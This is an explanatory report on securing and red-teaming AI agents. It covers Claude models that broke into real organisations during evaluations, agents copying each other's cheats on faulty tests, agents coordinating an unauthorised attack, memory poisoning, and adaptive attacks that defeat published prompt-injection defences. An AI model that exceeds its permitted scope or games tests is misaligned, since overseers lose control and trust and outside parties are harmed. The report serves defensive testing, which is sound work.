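Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests how well it can attack computer systems. In one type of exercise, the model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a test machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. An outside company, Irregular, built some of these exercises. Anthropic told the model in its prompts that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the exercises connected, and neither company had noticed. In seven test runs, Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations.

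The statement about internet access was false, but its writers believed it, and nobody had tried to trick the models. The prompts also set no limits on where a model could look for the hidden text, and in one exercise the fictional target happened to share its name with a real company's website.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), which followed a review of 141,006 test runs, described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (how well a model's conduct matches what its developers intend). It called the models' belief that they were in a simulation arguably reasonable. Anthropic revised this judgement in September, after studying the incidents more closely and discovering a fourth. It now identifies two kinds of misconduct: biased reasoning, in which the models disregarded or misread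 signs that they were on the real internet, and recklessness, in which they kept pursuing the task even when this could do harm. It found no evidence that the models tried to conceal evidence or had any goal beyond the exercise.

The strongest evidence of biased reasoning concerns Claude Mythos 5. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each tool result from its run, one at a time and without the preceding text. The copies rated 79% of the results as probably coming from real systems. During the run, the model's written reasoning clearly identified evidence of real systems in only about 1% of its actions. The model could evidently recognise the signs, but what it had already read and done led it to explain them away.

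In another experiment, researchers replayed parts of the run with an added reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read, but in only 40% when three more of its own steps followed the reminder. A tester who tried the reminder only at the end would have greatly overestimated how well it worked.

Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped its attack once it concluded that the target was real, but it usually continued when researchers replayed that part of the run.

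Anthropic's tests before release had never included a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope. Anthropic has since built one, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These figures are hard to interpret because the newer models took such actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in this test. The test therefore cannot fully show what a model would do if it mistook the real world for a simulation.

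### Harm that builds up in memory

The mail assistant's memory can cause a failure even if every note in it is correct. Suppose the user has a colleague and a supplier who are both called Maria. One note says that Maria is helping with the budget, meaning the colleague, and a later one gives Maria's new email address, meaning the supplier's. Neither note looks suspicious, but an assistant that retrieves them together may send the supplier the draft budget. If several people share an assistant, notes about one person can also mislead it about another. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this "unintentional cross-user contamination".

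Security researchers call the deliberate version memory poisoning. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested it on ten models with 1,227 cases. In each case, false or harmful information entered an agent's memory through a user's message, a tool result or another agent, and a later request showed whether it changed the agent's response. The models responded correctly 94% of the time with clean memory, but gave the response the attacker wanted in 63% of cases when their memory was poisoned and no defence was in place.

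One common defence checks each record for consistency before the agent stores it. The table gives the share of cases in which the attack still worked.

| What the attacker stores | No defence | Check before storing |
|---|---|---|
| One openly harmful record | 45% | 5% |
| Several records that do harm only in combination | 52% | 23% |
| A record that does nothing until a particular situation arises | 77% | 28% |

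The check works well against openly harmful records because everything wrong with them is visible when they arrive. The harm from the other two kinds depends on what the agent will retrieve or do later, which the check cannot examine.

To measure how much of the harm comes from the combination, Gao and colleagues removed records from what the agent retrieved and compared its responses. If removing one record changes the response by Δ₁, removing another changes it by Δ₂, and removing both changes it by Δ₁₂, the interaction is

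Δ₁ + Δ₂ − Δ₁₂.

A change from the wrong Maria to the right one counts as 1. The interaction is the sum of the effects of removing each note separately, minus the effect of removing both. If the assistant needs both notes to make the mistake, removing either or both prevents it, so the interaction is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If each note contributed half of the effect independently, it would be ½ + ½ − 1 = 0. For attacks that used several records, the interaction averaged 0.18, so combining records added to the harm. Using several defences together reduced successful attacks of all kinds to 11%, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean tasks.

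A test can miss the damage from hostile text if it ends with the session in which the agent reads that text. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) put hostile text into a single tool result and then gave the agent further ordinary tasks, each in a new session. With A-MEM, one of the five memory systems they compared, the attack succeeded in 25% of runs during the session in which the agent read the text, but in 46% of runs it succeeded at least once in a later session. The second figure covers more tasks, which gave the agent more chances to fail, but ordinary use would do the same. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026), another study of delayed attacks, reports that agents remained vulnerable to them even when few attacks succeeded within a single interaction.

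The MemoryDojo experiments also roughly measure how much an attacker gains by refining the hostile text. Across the five memory systems, the original text achieved the attacker's goal in a later session in 15% to 46% of runs. After another model had refined the text in practice runs against each system, this rose to 30% to 71%. The memory's contents also affected the results. When the researchers first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations and mixed different kinds of task, the refined attack never succeeded in a later session with Letta, but still did in 45% of runs with Memora.

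The choice of model also makes a large difference. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) used documents to plant false memories about the user. GPT-5.5 stored up to 99.8% of them, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 in a group of 200 cases about tool use.

Companies already use memory poisoning for advertising. Microsoft (2026) found web pages with "Summarize with AI" buttons containing prompts that also tried to make the visitor's assistant remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. It counted more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. A user who later asks for a recommendation would have no reason to connect the answer with the button.

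### Behaviour that spreads among agents

An agent can also pick up bad behaviour from other agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, and recorded each experiment's design and predictions in advance. The agents received programming problems with a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade agents to write code just to satisfy a test, and asked them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for instance by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

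Most experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated in 7% of cases when it worked alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code. Once the record contained a cheat that the automatic checker had labelled as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it also cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on a problem for five rounds and could see the unlabelled code that six neighbours had written in the previous round. One planted agent cheated every time. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

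This comparison alone doesn't prove that the agents copied one another. Cheating may be more common on some problems than others, and agents working on those problems would have more cheating neighbours even without copying. The experiments that changed only what an agent saw are better evidence, but they also show that copying isn't the whole explanation. When the record showed that six honest teammates had failed the faulty test, 14% of agents cheated without seeing anyone else cheat, compared with none when the record was empty.

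The agents that cheated when working with teammates had the same weights and the same rule against cheating as those that worked honestly alone. The main difference was the text they read, so the failure came from input. Reading the program that ran the agents would not have revealed it, because that program worked as intended. No attacker was involved, since the teammates were trying to complete their own tasks. Their code also contained no hidden instructions for a filter to find.

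The experiments do not fully match this description. Vaid planted the cheater in each network and chose problems with a faulty test. Someone could have found and corrected that test, which would have removed the reason to cheat. But real projects contain faulty tests by accident, and cheating also arose without a planted example. In teams that started with an empty record, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, after the instructions told them that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted.

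Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better, at least when nobody had accepted the cheat. With one cheater in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two warnings.

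Other results suggest the spread has limits. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems, so it is unknown whether a mail assistant, for example, would stop asking for approval after reading that other assistants had skipped this step. However, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined a real incident in which OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a multi-day attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

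### Safety as a property of the whole system

Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, has long argued that engineers cannot establish safety by checking parts one at a time. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), she writes that "safety is a system property, not a component property". For example, the same file-sending tool may be safe in an assistant that reads only its user's notes but unsafe in one that also reads strangers' mail.

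This approach comes from system safety, which aerospace engineers developed in the 1950s for American ballistic missiles, according to MIT News. The trade publication Control quotes Leveson as saying that accidents increasingly happen "even though nothing failed", because of problems in the design and in how components interact. A spare component doesn't prevent these accidents, because it helps only when the first one breaks. Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. Designers identify the states that could lead to a loss and build in constraints that keep the system out of them.

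Leveson applies the same method to security in the conference slides *A Systems Approach to Safety and Cybersecurity*. The slides define both a hazard and a vulnerability as a state that will lead to a loss, whether accidental or intentional, under the worst conditions in the system's surroundings. For the mail assistant, one such state is having a confidential file ready to send to an outsider without the user's approval. Preventing that state protects against confusing notes and other agents' bad examples as well as hostile emails.

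### Emergent, or only not modelled?

Leveson calls safety an emergent property, meaning that it arises from the interaction of parts. A critic could reply that people often call a failure "emergent" when they didn't model it. Request smuggling, for example, seemed unpredictable when researchers tested one web server at a time, but tools could look for it once researchers tested two together.

The critic is right that a failure of the whole system need not be unpredictable, and Leveson's position supports this. Surfing Complexity (2020), a blog that compares schools of thought about safety, summarises her position as the view that accidents always result from design errors. In this sense, "emergent" means that a property belongs to the whole system, not that nobody could have foreseen it. Calling a failure emergent therefore doesn't show that the company could not have prevented it.

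A threat model that allowed for a supposedly isolated exercise not being isolated would have caught the internet connection in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the runs in real time could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. But a network check would not have dealt with the models' conduct. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which the testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet and it took unauthorised actions there. Anthropic had seen milder forms of the same misconduct in earlier models, so it had reason to test for worse, but it didn't know how severe the problem was.

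Published threat models already cover memory poisoning. Microsoft matched the advertising prompts to entries in MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Some leaks between users have a straightforward remedy. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which keeping each user's records separate, or checking who owns a record before using it, stopped an agent from disclosing one user's data to another.

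Neither measure would prevent the mistake about the two Marias, because both notes belong to the same user. A threat model can include the general risk that true notes will mislead the assistant when combined, but nobody can review every combination, since a memory with 1,000 notes has 499,500 pairs. The designer has to limit what the assistant can do with a wrong conclusion, for instance by making it show the user the recipient's full name and company before it sends a file.

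A threat model of the teams of programming agents could have identified the shared record as a way for one agent's behaviour to influence the others. Research on how people conform to a group also gave reason to expect imitation, and Vaid correctly predicted that agents would copy an accepted cheat more often than a rejected one. But a diagram of the system could not have shown that GPT-5.6 Luna would be so easily influenced while Claude Opus 5.5 would not. A developer relying on the diagram might also have expected a reviewer's rejection to stop the cheating. Someone had to run the agents together to find out that about a third of them would cheat anyway.

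## What adversarial testing of agents has to cover

Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it with permission. To test its mail assistant this way, a company first agrees with the testers on what counts as harm, such as a salary file reaching an outsider. The testers send the assistant emails, watch what it does, and revise the emails until they cause that harm or run out of time. They can combine several routes in one attack, as a criminal would.

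### Red-teaming and similar tests

The Cloud Security Alliance describes a penetration test as a simulated attack that identifies and exploits vulnerabilities, and red-teaming as the simulation of a complex, multi-stage attack by a determined adversary, often to test whether an organisation detects and responds to it (THE Journal, *Cloud Security Alliance Issues Recommendations on Using AI for 'Offensive Security'*, 2024). A penetration tester might find SQL injection in the mail assistant's file search, show that it gives access to the database, and move on to the next component. A red team may not need a faulty component, because the assistant could send the salary file even when every tool works as built.

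A fixed benchmark such as AgentDojo runs the same prepared attacks against every system, so results are easy to compare. But real attackers rewrite an attack when it fails. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, recommends testing each system with attacks developed for that system. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes an older Claude model that resisted AgentDojo's prepared attacks well but was far more vulnerable to attacks written for it.

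In a jailbreak test of a bare model, the tester judges only the text of the reply. This doesn't show whether a mail assistant would send a draft budget to a stranger, because the bare model has no budget and no tool for sending one.

The categories overlap in practice. CAISI's testers, for example, used AgentDojo's simulated office but wrote new attacks for it. The name of the test in a report is therefore less informative than whether the testers revised their attacks and whether the model had access to its tools.

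### Channels, tools and permissions

EchoLeak began with an email from an outsider, so a test plan for an agent should start by listing every channel through which text can reach the model. For the mail assistant, these include email bodies, subject lines, senders' names, attachments, text inside images, file names, notes in memory and error messages from tools.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes multi-stage injections, in which the first text directs the model to a second resource containing further instructions. A tester who tries each channel separately would miss these, so the plan should include combinations, such as an email that refers to a shared file.

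Code analysis can supply much of the list of paths to test. If a scanner reports every path from untrusted text to a sensitive tool, the red team can make sure to try each one at least once. But some channels aren't in the code. The company may have given suppliers access to a shared folder after installing the assistant, and only someone who examines the installed system will find that.

The agent under test also needs the tools and permissions it will have in use, because a test can reveal only harms the agent is able to cause. AgentDojo's original scenarios left out some serious harms, so CAISI added scenarios for three kinds. It gave the agent a command line in an isolated environment that represented the user's computer, then tested whether hostile text could make the agent download and run a program. It also tested whether the agent could be made to steal data in bulk or send personalised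 phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet.

Tests should give the assistant the same permissions it has in real use, as well as the same tools. If the real assistant can search the personnel folder, a test account without access to that folder will make the assistant look safer than it is. Testers should also look for ways for information to get out that people don't usually think of as tools. In EchoLeak, the data left through an image that the browser loaded automatically.

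### Harms as checkable outcomes

The state of the system after a run is a better way to judge whether an attack succeeded than the assistant's reply. The reply may not mention what the assistant did, and two readers may disagree about whether it shows that the attack worked. Ordinary code can inspect the system's state, including the messages in the sent folder, the permissions on each file, the contents of memory and the record of network requests.

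Suppose *R*(*f*) is the set of people who may read file *f*. The company can then require that, whenever the assistant sends *f* to a recipient *r*,

*r* is in *R*(*f*), or the user approved sending *f* to *r*.

The check is the same for every attack, but it covers only whole files. The assistant could also read the salary file and describe it in the text of a message. Testers can put a unique marker in a dummy file and search outgoing messages for it. Finding the marker proves a leak, but the search can miss a leak if the assistant paraphrases the file. A more cautious check flags every message the assistant sends to an outsider after reading a restricted file. A person then reviews the flagged messages, some of which will be harmless.

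Testers should also report results for each harm separately. CAISI compared five attacker goals. The mildest was to make the agent send a harmless email to an untrusted recipient, and the most elaborate was to make it send out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. An average success rate over such different goals is hard to interpret, because an attack that steals files in a few per cent of runs may matter more than one that usually gets a harmless email sent.

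An attack can also cause harm without leaking data or triggering a forbidden action. Vassilev and colleagues divide the effects of indirect prompt injection into loss of privacy, integrity and availability. An email could make the assistant spend hours on a pointless task, or stop it from searching files by falsely stating that it isn't allowed to. The user's work wouldn't get done, even though no private data would leave the company.

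Every run therefore needs a second check of whether the assistant completed the user's own task. This also prevents an assistant from passing a test for leaking files by email simply because it refuses to send anything. For the same reason, Vassilev and colleagues recommend measuring a defence's different effects together instead of one at a time.

Recording what the model attempted also helps. Suppose it tries to send the salary file in half the runs, and a permission check blocks it every time. The outcome is safe, but the company now knows safety depends entirely on that check.

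### The attacker's knowledge and number of attempts

A test result means little unless the report describes the attacker the testers imitated. The mail assistant may withstand a stranger who can send it an email but can't see how the assistant handles it, and still fail against a customer who has bought the same product and can practise on their own copy, watching every tool call. A supplier may be able to write to a shared folder that the assistant trusts more than its mail.

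It is safer to assume that attackers know the system prompt, since extracting it is a known attack. They may not need detailed knowledge of the target's surroundings. The attacks that CAISI's testers developed on one set of office tasks also worked on held-out office tasks and in AgentDojo's three other settings.

A test plan should specify separately how many times testers will repeat an attack and how many times they can revise it after a failure. A model may respond differently to the same text each time, so repetition measures how often an attack succeeds by chance. Testers also need revisions to measure what an attacker can learn from failed attempts. AgentDojo normally counts one attempt per attack. CAISI repeated each of its five attacks 25 times and found that considerably more of them succeeded. Repeated attempts better represent an attacker who can send emails for free.

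### Later sessions, other agents and safeguards

Hostile text in memory may take effect only in a later session, so testers should continue with ordinary tasks in new sessions and check the outcome of each. They should run the test with both an empty memory and a full one, since existing notes affected the results in the MemoryDojo experiments.

Long sessions need similar care, as Anthropic's replays with a reminder showed. Testers should place both hostile text and safety reminders at several points in a long task, because a single point might happen to be the one where the assistant performs best.

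The mail assistant will also exchange messages with other people's assistants. Vassilev and colleagues describe how a hostile email could spread by making each assistant that reads it send similar emails to all its user's contacts. A test of one assistant can detect the first of these emails, but testing whether the next assistant would pass them on requires several assistants with test mailboxes on a closed network. Vaid's experiments are a reason to also test groups without an attacker, for example by having assistants read a record in which one of them skipped the approval step and nobody objected.

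The test should use the company's own safeguards and settings, since it may have turned off a filter or allowed more outside websites than the default. Testing with this setup gives the best estimate of the risk. Repeating the test with one safeguard off at a time shows what each contributes.

An approval step is harder to test because it includes a person. Testers who know an attack is coming will read each request more carefully than a busy employee would. A realistic test mixes a few bad requests with many harmless ones and uses people who don't know which are which. Participants should agree to such a test beforehand.

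### Innocent input and repeated tests

Testers also need to include awkward but innocent situations, which attackers have no particular reason to try. They could name two contacts Maria, make a file search return nothing, or forward a long discussion in which an old request no longer applies. These tests have no attacker's goal to check for, so someone has to write down the correct result in advance, including which Maria the user means.

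The results apply to one combination of model, prompt, tools and settings. The flaw in Kiro Web, for example, affected only agents that ran certain models. If the mail assistant uses a model on a vendor's servers, the vendor may change the weights while the company's code stays the same. The company should therefore repeat the test when it learns of a new model version and when its developers change a prompt or a tool.

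ETSI (2026), the European telecommunications standards institute, has also announced a method for continuous assessment, saying that one-time audits are no longer sufficient for AI systems that keep changing.

Rerunning old attacks shows whether a fixed failure has come back. It doesn't show much about new attacks, particularly if the developers have used the old ones to train a model or adjust a filter. The team also needs time to look for new attacks.

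### A coverage table for the mail assistant

The table applies these requirements to the mail assistant. Each row lists an entry point, a harm to look for and a way to tell whether that harm occurred.

| Entry point | Outcome to check | How to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Email from a stranger | The assistant sends a file to someone who may not read it | Compare the mail server's log with the file's permitted readers and the user's approvals |
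| Attachment or shared file | Private information leaves through a link or image in the reply | Record every network request, including those to permitted sites, and search for markers from dummy files; a person reviews doubtful requests |
| Sender's name | A reply meant for a colleague goes to an impostor | Compare the recipient's address with the colleague's real address |
| Note in memory | A planted note changes what the assistant does in a later session | Run the later task with and without the note, several times each, and compare the final states |
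| Message from another assistant | The assistant passes hostile text on | Inspect the other test mailboxes on the closed network |
| One email among the day's mail | The summary is false or leaves out something important | Compare it with a list of facts that the testers put in the mailbox; a person decides unclear cases |
| Email that the assistant reads during a long task | The task never finishes, or uses far too much computing time | Set limits on time and model calls, and check whether the user's task is complete |
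| Email that affects an approval request | The user approves one thing and the assistant does another | Compare what the user saw with the message and attachment that the assistant sent |
| Ordinary mail from two people called Maria | The message goes to the wrong one | Compare the recipient with the person named in the test's written answer |
| File search that fails or finds nothing | The assistant sends the wrong file or reports that it sent one when it didn't | Compare its report and the mail server's log with the written answer |

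Even this short list produces many tests. The first eight rows involve an attacker. Testing them with three kinds of attacker, an empty and a full memory, and two common settings takes 8 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 96 cases. The two rows without an attacker add eight more. Running each case 25 times takes 104 × 25 = 2,600 runs.

A computer can handle that number, but if each case has only one version of the text, a full table tests just 104 of the texts the assistant could receive, which isn't thorough. The testers still have to decide which texts to spend time revising, and a sensible place to start is the rows where a single mistake exposes the most sensitive data.

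### What the published frameworks include

A company could start from the lists and methods that several organisations publish. One is OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of risks that the security company NeuralTrust dates to 9 December 2025. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* includes goal hijacking, supply-chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory poisoning, insecure communication between agents, and the exploitation of people's trust in agents. Auth0's *Why Your AI Agents Need an Identity Layer* (2026) adds tool misuse and the abuse of identities and privileges. The remaining two risks are cascading failures and rogue agents.

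The list helps a team check whether it has forgotten a part of the system, especially memory and other agents. But it is not a test procedure, and it can't determine how many attempts to allow. The case of the wrong Maria also doesn't clearly fit any of the ten categories. In addition, a risk in one category can lead to a risk in another. The security company Straiker gives the example of a hijacked goal that leads to tool misuse and then to cascading failures, which people miss because they trust the agent's confident output. A team that tests each category separately may never see the whole sequence.

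According to Aikido, another security company, OWASP also recommends "least agency", which means giving an agent only as much autonomy as its task requires. A red team can apply this to the table by checking whether the assistant needs each tool, since removing an unneeded tool would also remove the rows that depend on it.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy is more precise about attackers, classifying attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the system's life at which they occur. However, its section on agents has only two paragraphs, and Vassilev and colleagues describe security research on agents as in its early stages. They also exclude failures that occur outside adversarial use. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition that focuses on agents and has a separate index of attacks on them. The draft refers to AI as "super intelligence", or SI,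 and is open for comment until 18 December. It should cover agents more fully, but it is still a taxonomy of attacks, so a company will need another source for test cases that involve no attacker.

CAISI's work and the CSA's guide are more useful for running the test itself. CAISI explains how to adapt attacks, separate outcomes and count repeated attempts, although its experiments cover only hijacking. In early 2026 it also asked the public how to measure the security of agents, according to CADE's *US standards body seeks input on securing AI agent systems*. The request suggests that CAISI doesn't consider the question settled.

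The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) comes closest to a complete test plan. It covers twelve categories of threat, with test scenarios, objectives, measures and remedies for each. AppSec Adventures' *CSA Playbook Empowers Continuous Red‑Teaming of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) lists several of these categories, including bypassing human oversight, collusion between agents, and hiding where an action came from. The last matters because a company that can't trace an action to its source may be unable to repair the failure. The guide also includes hallucination, in which a model makes up false information. This brings it closer to covering failures that happen without an attacker, though it focuses mainly on what attackers can exploit.

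ETSI's documents concern an organisation's duties more than particular attacks. In December 2025, ETSI adopted the European standard EN 304 223, the successor to its specification TS 104 223. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) sets out 13 principles that run from a system's design to its disposal, including one that requires appropriate testing and another that requires monitoring. EN 304 223 also treats major updates as significant changes that call for a new assessment, according to Management Solutions' *AI cybersecurity standard (ETSI EN 304 223)*.

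The vocabulary of ETSI's standard fits agents less well. The standard doesn't define "agent", and it defines data poisoning as introducing malicious data into training datasets. That definition excludes a hostile note in the mail assistant's memory, although such a note can have a similar effect. A company could therefore follow the standard's terms closely and still not test memory. The standard gives companies a reason to keep testing, but they would need OWASP's list or the CSA's guide to decide what to test in an agent.

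### Testing the model or the whole product

Developers of language models often test the model, but a company that sells a mail assistant is also responsible for everything around it. There is a good case for concentrating on the model, because thousands of products may use the same one and a weakness found there can be fixed for all of them. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a competition in which people attacked 13 models in simulated agents. Some attacks worked across several models and scenarios, and CAISI suggests that the models may share weaknesses in how they follow instructions. The number of successful attacks also differed sharply between models, which can help a company choose between them.

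When a model obeys an attacker's instruction, the harm depends on the rest of the product. EchoLeak needed a faulty link filter and a Microsoft service that would fetch an outside address, and testing the model alone could not have found either. Good design can also make up for a weak model. An easily fooled assistant that cannot send anything to strangers may be safer than an unrestricted assistant with a much better model.

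The choice depends on the claim the test has to support. A model test can support the claim that one model resists hijacking better than another in similar agents, but not that a particular mail assistant is safe to install, because the model's tester doesn't know which files the assistant can open. Supporting that second claim requires testing the product. If the product fails, its developer usually can't change the model's weights, so the model's vendor also needs to hear about attacks that exploit the model. ETSI recognises this division of work by indicating which parties are mainly responsible for each principle.

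### Whether to test on live systems

A test on the company's real system can find problems that a test on a copy would miss, such as a forgotten shared folder or a setting that someone changed years ago. It also avoids the risk that a model will act differently once it concludes that its surroundings are simulated.

An agent under test can affect people who never agreed to the test. A red team's client can only authorise testing of its own systems. In the incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations, the testers thought they were using an isolated environment.

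In October, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance on preventing and handling such incidents. Its ten practices include technical controls, monitoring, and checking that containment works before an agent resumes its activity. Johnson calls it the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing isolated test environments in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026). Parnes objects that it leaves victims dangerously exposed in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (2026). The guidance does include coordination with affected parties, but because it is voluntary, victims cannot count on developers to follow it.

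Its central definition is also narrower than a red team needs. A "control incident" is one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an adversary instructed. If a tester's email hijacks the mail assistant and makes it send a real customer's file to an outsider, that would not count as a control incident, because an adversarial source directed the action. The practices would still help, but a company should write its own rules to include this case.

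For most rows of the coverage table, a live test isn't worth the danger, because a close copy of the system with the same settings and dummy data can reveal the same failures. The testers should confirm by technical means that the copy has no outside connection, since a statement in the prompt that it is isolated does not isolate it. A small live test can then check details where the copy may differ from the real system, such as folder permissions and the list of permitted websites. If the testers use a dummy file and their own accounts and receiving mailbox, and block messages to anyone else, a successful attack will only send them a worthless file.

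## How much a red-team result proves

Most red-team reports give an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker reaches the goal. Anthropic once reported a rate of 1% against an adaptive attacker, meaning one who revises the attack in response to the defence and earlier failures. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, that rate is still a meaningful risk. One reason is that attackers can usually try more than once.

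### From one attempt to many

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 63% chance in 100. A success rate therefore means little without the number of attempts. The report also has to state whether the rate counts attempts or tasks. If testers attack 20 tasks 50 times each and succeed once on each of ten tasks, they have succeeded in 1% of attempts but on half of the tasks.

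Suppose the red team attacks the mail assistant 500 times and never succeeds. The true success rate may still be above zero, because a team can be unlucky. If the rate is *p*, the chance of 500 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^500, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.6%. A higher rate would have produced at least one success in more than 95% of such tests. A shortcut called the rule of three puts the upper limit on the rate at about 3/*n* after *n* trials without a success, with 95% confidence.

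If each attempt has a 0.6% chance of success, an attacker who tries 250 times has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. So a system can withstand 500 attacks in testing even though a patient attacker would probably break it. To show that an attacker with 250 tries has at most a 1% chance of succeeding, the team would need about 75,000 attempts without a success.

Even 500 attempts may amount to a much smaller test if many of them repeat the same email. If the team wrote 20 emails and sent each one 25 times, it has learned a lot about those emails but has sampled only 20 of the emails an attacker might write. If none of the 20 worked, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of such emails that would work is about 14%.

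Real results don't follow the formula exactly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for a late-2025 model from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, at least one of ten attempts succeeded 33.6% of the time, and at least one of 100 succeeded 63% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, each with a 4.7% chance of success, the last two figures would have been 38% and 99%.

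A likely reason is that the average combined easy and hard tasks. Suppose an attack has a 2% chance per attempt on half of the tasks and no chance on the rest. The average is 1%, but after 100 attempts the attacker would succeed on only about 43% of the tasks, compared with about 63% if every task had a 1% chance. Differences between tasks make the formula overestimate the attacker's success. It underestimates that success if the attacker learns from failures, because later attempts are then more likely to succeed.

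### Attacks outside the testers' set

The rule of three works for a factory inspector because the sample comes from the same production line as the goods customers receive. A red team can't assume that its tests represent real attacks in the same way. Suppose all 500 test emails ask outright for a confidential file, and the assistant refuses every time. An attacker might instead present the request as a routine step in the user's own task. If the assistant always complies, its failure rate against this attacker is 100%, even though it was 0% in testing. Sending 5,000 more outright requests would lower the calculated limit on the failure rate to about 0.05%, but that limit still wouldn't apply to this attacker.

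In CAISI's 2025 hijacking tests, an older Claude model did much worse against attacks written for it than against other attacks. The model was the same throughout, so the difference came from the attacks alone.

### Twelve defences against an adaptive attacker

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined how much the good results reported for published defences depended on weak attacks. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, studied 12 defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

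In every attack, the attacker repeatedly wrote hostile text, tried it on the defended system, scored the result, and used the best attempts to write the next ones. In one version, a language model wrote the text and a second model rated from 1 to 10 how close each attempt came to succeeding. In another, the researchers used reinforcement learning to update the attacking model's weights, rewarding it for higher scores. For each defence, they chose the method they thought most likely to work.

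| How the defence works | Defence | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the prompt to emphasise the user's task or forbid harmful behaviour | Spotlighting | Over 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | Meta SecAlign | 96% |
| Uses a separate classifier to detect attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Over 90% each |
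| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Runs a hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

AgentDojo's prepared attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign. These three defences blocked almost no attacks other than those their developers could look up in advance.

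MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, they probably came from hostile text and not from the user. An attacker who didn't know how MELON works still succeeded 76% of the time, because some texts happened to work only in the first run. An attacker who knew the design could deliberately write text that had a different effect in the second run.

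Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with $20,000 in prizes and over 500 participants, who could watch the agent's tool calls and revise their text. The participants defeated all 40 challenges. In a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. This shows that a failed automated attack is weak evidence of safety. It doesn't show that a single expert would do better than the program, because the comparison is between hundreds of people and one program.

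Automatic scoring also caused problems. One attacking model learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, without finding a real weakness, so the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand. A company that relies on a program to count successes can also undercount them if the program misses a real one.

The results are convincing evidence that these defences fail against a determined attacker, but weaker evidence of how often ordinary attackers would succeed. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker plenty of computing power and didn't try to measure how little would be enough to break each defence. The search also had access to the classifiers' confidence scores, which a stranger emailing the mail assistant normally couldn't see. The researchers still consider classifiers useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

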